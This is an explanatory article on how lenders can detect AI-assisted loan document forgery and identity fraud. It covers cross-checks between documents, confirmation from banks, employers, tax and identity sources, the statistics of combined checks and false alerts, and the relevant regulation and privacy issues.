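Software can compare every number in a file with every other without getting tired. It can check the arithmetic inside each document, whether the net pay on a payslip matches the deposits on the bank statement, and whether the taxpayer number is the same on every form. Martin (2026), in *AI-altered loan documents put broker verification under scrutiny*, reports that Christa Malkin of the Australian broker network AFG sees altered documents fail on such details more often than on their overall look. Her examples include running balances that don't add up and salary deposits that don't match the payslips.

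Suppose Ana changes her net pay to 8,310 euros and submits three months of bank statements. Each month's deposit has to rise by 6,000 euros to match the payslip, so the closing balance has to be 18,000 euros higher unless she also invents some spending. If she wrote on the form that her savings are 1,000 euros, the higher balance contradicts it, and the lender can ask her why. Every extra document adds figures that have to agree with the others, and someone editing by hand will easily miss one.

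Cross-checking documents against each other cannot catch a forger whose software fills in all of them from the same plausible false record. The check has to accept the payslip and bank statement that follow from any financial record an honest applicant could have. It therefore has to accept the forger's documents too, because an honest person with that record would submit the same two. Stricter rules cannot solve this because they can only reject more records, including true ones.

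The 14 valid concerns in the reviewer study all depended on the forger's contradictions. Ren and colleagues did not test a fully consistent set of documents, and they point out that reviewers given one might have found other evidence or asked the issuer.

Comparing applications from different applicants works even when each forgery is internally consistent. The Mortgage & Finance Association of Australia (MFAA), which represents brokers, tells its members to watch for the same supporting information in several applications (Martin, 2026, *Broker bodies spell out what to do when loan documents look altered*). A forger can avoid such matches only by inventing new details each time, so large-scale fraud takes more work.

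Cross-checks also flag honest people. An applicant may have several accounts or a new address, and one form may show the full account number while another shows only the last digits. Seward mentions borrowers who cross out an account number because they are uncomfortable sharing it. Ren and colleagues did not measure how often such cases would trigger an automated check.

### What each source can confirm

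Confirmation from the source takes the evidence out of the forger's control, because the lender gets the fact from the bank, employer or authority that holds it. NIST's *Identity Proofing Overview* distinguishes validation, which establishes that a document is genuine and its details are accurate, from verification, which establishes that the applicant is the person the document describes. Lenders easily confuse the two, but a check can establish one without the other.

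| Channel | What a positive answer establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bank-data connection | The account received these payments | Why somebody made them, and debts held elsewhere |
| Payroll record | The employer recorded this wage | Whether the job is real |
| Tax record | Somebody declared this income | Whether it has changed since |
| Identity-number check | The name, birth date and number belong together | Whether the applicant is that person |
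| Passport chip | The issuing state signed these details | Whether the applicant is the holder |
| Signed digital credential | The issuer vouched for these facts | Whether the rightful holder is using the phone |

With a bank-data connection, often called open banking, Ana logs in to her bank and agrees to share her transactions. The bank sends them to the lender or to an intermediary, so the lender doesn't need her PDF statement. A payslip for 8,310 euros would then not match deposits of 2,310 euros.

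But Malkin warns about "salary staging", in which genuine deposits create a false impression of a salary. The bank would report these payments accurately, and she warns that data from the source can confirm that the figures are genuine and still be incomplete. A cheaper check, the micro-deposit, establishes even less. The lender sends a few cents to the account and asks the applicant for the exact amount. A correct answer shows that the applicant can see the account, but it doesn't verify their income.

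An employer or its payroll provider can confirm a wage directly. The lender should find their contact details independently, because the telephone number on a forged payslip may lead to the forger. Blake Buchanan of Specialist Finance Group, another Australian broker network, told Martin that some would-be fraudsters pay for payroll subscriptions to generate proper-looking payslips. The payroll company would have a record of such a payslip, so asking it would not expose the fraud. Buchanan says comparing the payslips with bank statements and tax records catches these cases.

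Tax records are harder to inflate because declaring more income usually means paying more tax. They can also reveal exaggeration on a large scale. Ren and colleagues cite research by the economists Mian and Sufi, who compared incomes on US mortgage applications from 2002 to 2005 with incomes reported to the tax authority in the same areas, and concluded that the applications overstated income. Tax data is also useful for self-employed borrowers, who have no employer to confirm their income. However, last year's return may describe a business that has since failed.

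In an identity-number check, the lender asks an official or approved service whether a name, date of birth and number match. This stops invented combinations but not stolen ones. The Delhi syndicate allegedly used the real details of nearly 50 people, which would have matched. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* therefore does not accept knowledge of a Social Security number as evidence of identity. It also requires a search of death records and measures to stop rejected applicants from learning which of their details were right. Otherwise, a thief with some of a person's details could use the check to find the rest.

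### How a signature protects a chip or a credential

A passport chip holds the owner's details m and a digital signature s. The issuing state used a secret key to calculate s from h(m), a short digest of the details. Anyone who has the state's public key can test whether s fits h(m). If a forger changes one digit of the birth date, the digest changes and the old signature no longer fits. The forger cannot calculate a new signature without the secret key, so this protection does not depend on how good the forgery looks.

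The signature does not prove that the chip is the original, because somebody could copy both the signed data (m) and the signature (s) to another chip. Many passports therefore contain a second secret key that never leaves the chip. The reader sends a random number, and the chip has to sign it with this key. Das and colleagues warn that relay attacks can still work, because the attacker's equipment passes messages between the lender's reader and a genuine passport somewhere else. Reading a chip remotely requires suitable hardware, though many recent phones have it.

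A signed digital credential, such as a mobile driving licence, applies the same principle to data on a phone. Some formats let the issuer protect each fact separately, so Ana can reveal her date of birth without her address. The phone can also hold a secret key, which makes a copied credential useless on another device.

These credentials mostly cover identity. An employer's signature on Ana's payslip would protect her income figure in the same way, unless the employer was dishonest and signed a false payslip.

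### Stolen accounts, synthetic identities and collusion

A source can confirm accurate information that belongs to someone other than the applicant. A thief who controls Ana's phone and bank login can share her real transactions and report the correct micro-deposit amount. In the Indian cases, the suspects allegedly changed the phone numbers linked to victims' identity records. NIST recommends checking whether a phone number has recently moved to a new user or device. It also requires the identity service to notify the person at a validated address after the check, with instructions for disputing it. Such a notice might have alerted the Delhi resident before loans damaged his credit score, unless it went to a number the thieves had already changed.

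A synthetic identity combines invented details with real ones, such as a child's identity number. The person does not exist, but may still have a bank account, a credit file and a few years of on-time payments. The bank and the credit bureau will confirm what is in their records. Peter Idziak, a US mortgage attorney, told Sexton that synthetic identities and fraud over property ownership are still a bigger issue than fake bank statements, despite the attention the statements get.

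NIST distinguishes authoritative sources from credible ones. An authoritative source issued the document or has direct access to the issuer's records, while a credible source may combine information from several databases. A synthetic identity that has entered several of those databases will look well supported, so a lender should check with the issuer where it can.

Collusion is harder still to detect, because the source itself may lie. For a self-employed borrower, that source may be the accountant who certifies their income. Brownlee (2026) reports in *Police raid accounting firm as part of investigation into major fraud syndicate* that Australian police charged three accountants and two alleged money mules over large-scale loan fraud in September 2026. No court has tested those charges. Tchetchenian (2026) reports in *AUSTRAC refers brokers to authorities in mortgage fraud probe* that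 AUSTRAC also warned lenders and broker networks when it referred suspected brokers to other authorities.

Tchetchenian adds that most of the suspect loans in AUSTRAC's ten-bank analysis were linked to Sydney properties. A single lender might have seen only a few ordinary applications. Shared data can reveal that the same adviser or employer is linked to many loans, even if every confirmation looks sound.

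### When three checks are worth one

Suppose a document check misses 30% of attacks, a face match 10% and a liveness check 5%. If they fail independently, the combined miss rate is

0.30 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.0015, or 0.15%

An attacker would get through about once in 667 attempts. Vendors like such calculations, but the correct formula is

P(all miss) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

where A, B and C are misses by the three checks. P(B | A) is the chance that the face match fails on an attack that has already got past the document check. A skilled attacker is likely to do well at both, which would make this chance higher than 10%. Without knowing how the failures overlap, the lender can be sure only that the combined rate is no higher than the lowest individual rate. That is 5%, or 33 times the first estimate.

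Even the 5% limit applies only to the kinds of attack in the tests. An injected video can defeat the face match and the liveness check together, because both analyse the same false stream. The document check is then the only one left, and 30% of these attacks succeed. If a fifth of attackers can inject video in this way and the rest face all three independent checks, the combined miss rate is

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 0.15% = 6.1%

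or about 41 times the original figure. Adding another program to analyse the same video may do little to reduce this. A bank-data connection should help more, since the attacker has to deceive the bank as well. But a hijacked phone number could receive both the bank's login code and the lender's confirmation code, and those two checks would then fail together too.

### The cost of false alerts

Alerts require the same care. If 100 of 10,000 applications contain forgeries, a detector that catches 70% of them and has a 5% false-alarm rate produces 70 true alerts and 495 false ones (5% of 9,900). About one alert in eight is correct. At 15 minutes each, the 565 alerts would take about 141 hours to review.

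A forgery detector's usefulness depends on how the lender reviews the documents it flags. If the detector flags 70 of 100 forgeries and reviewers, judging by eye, recognise half of those, the lender stops only 35. If the lender refuses an application only when the software and the reviewer agree, it turns away fewer honest applicants, but it lets through every forgery that either one misses.

Refusing anyone who fails any check turns away more honest applicants than using a single check. Three checks with independent false-alarm rates of 5% would together flag 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, of honest applicants, which is about 1,400 in every 10,000.

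Confirmation from the source is a much better second step because it can clear people. If Ana's bank confirms the deposits of 2,310 euros, the lender can usually close the alert about her payslip without deciding whether the font looked odd. But a lender that checks only flagged applications with the bank won't check the 30 forgeries that the detector missed. Checking everybody would cost 20,000 euros at an assumed two euros a query. If each of those 30 applicants wants 15,000 euros, 450,000 euros of lending is at stake. Checking everybody looks worthwhile on these figures, though real prices and losses will differ.

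Seward says finding a bad file late is expensive because the lender has already paid to process it.

### Rules and availability

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) bind US federal agencies, and private lenders can adopt them. For remote identity checks, they require an automated document check to accept no more than 10% of false documents and reject no more than 10% of genuine ones. The best public model in the test by Das and colleagues had an equal error rate of 13.8% and would have failed. With 100 forgeries among 10,000 applications, a product exactly at both limits would accept ten forgeries and reject 990 honest applicants.

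The limit for face matching is far stricter, at one false match in 10,000. NIST also requires services to capture the document live, use controls against injected media and check submitted images for signs of tampering. It acknowledges that these measures cannot stop every injection attack. Services must also guard against collusion by their own staff and give applicants a way to challenge a failed fraud check. All these rules concern identity, so a lender that followed them would still not know whether Ana earns 8,310 euros.

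The sources a lender can check depend on the country. Banks in the EU and the UK must let authorised providers read a customer's payment-account data with the customer's consent, and Australia has a similar scheme, the Consumer Data Right. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted a comparable rule in 2024 but reopened it in 2025. With consent, US lenders can obtain tax transcripts from the Internal Revenue Service and check a name, birth date and Social Security number with the Social Security Administration. Australia has a government service that compares identity documents with the issuers' records. A 2024 EU regulation requires member states to offer digital identity wallets by about the end of 2026, and the UK certifies private identity services.

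Lending rules generally require lenders to verify income but not to confirm it directly with the source, so a lender could satisfy the wording of such rules and still rely on a good forgery. US mortgage lenders must use reasonably reliable third-party records, which can include payslips supplied by the applicant. UK mortgage lenders may not accept self-certified income. Under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, lenders must check information against independently verifiable documents where necessary.

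In Australia, brokers have their own duty to verify a borrower's finances, and Buchanan stresses that passing a document to the lender does not fulfil it. Brokers arrange 81.6% of new home loans, according to the MFAA, so a data connection available only to lenders would be used late in most applications. The MFAA wants brokers to have access to tax-office income data with the client's consent. The Finance Brokers Association of Australia supports digital checks but says they should complement a broker's judgement. These associations have an interest in defending the broker's role, but a conversation might reveal things that a data feed might not, such as salary staging.

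When a broker suspects a document, both associations advise pausing the application, recording the concern, keeping the original and seeking independent confirmation. Malkin would ask the client first, because there may be an innocent explanation.

### Privacy and people without digital records

A bank-data connection shows a lender Ana's income, but her transactions may also reveal a medical condition, a religious donation or money she sends to a relative. NIST limits identity services to the minimum personal information necessary for their purpose. A lender could follow the same principle by asking an intermediary only for monthly salary totals. This would protect Ana's privacy, but it would also hide the outgoing payments that might expose a staged salary.

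Other people have no records to share. NIST's examples include people without a bank account or with little credit history, people experiencing homelessness, disaster victims and victims of identity theft. NIST recommends using trusted referees and accepting references from people who can vouch for an applicant. Trusted referees are trained to make decisions about applicants with missing or mismatched evidence. Both routes take staff time and will usually be slower than an automated check.

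The brokers and US firms quoted here give no figures for the amount of fraud that source verification prevents or the number of honest applicants it delays or excludes. A lender can find out by checking a random sample of unflagged applications with the source and counting the mismatches. It should also record how many people abandon the application when asked to connect a bank account, and follow up with some of them, since both fraudsters and people worried about privacy will leave at that point.

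An alternative route also attracts fraud if its checks are easier to beat. FinCEN described applicants who claimed technical glitches to avoid a live video check, and a forger could equally claim to have no online banking. NIST therefore expects each route to give comparable assurance overall. Suppose 500 honest applicants cannot connect an account and all 100 forgers falsely claim the same. Forgeries would make up 17% of the 600 applications on the paper route, compared with 1% of all applications. The same detector would produce 70 true alerts and only 25 false ones, so careful individual checks would be much easier to justify there. The lender could telephone employers at numbers it has found itself, or see applicants in person. It should not treat the lack of a bank connection as evidence of fraud, because five of every six people on that route would be honest.
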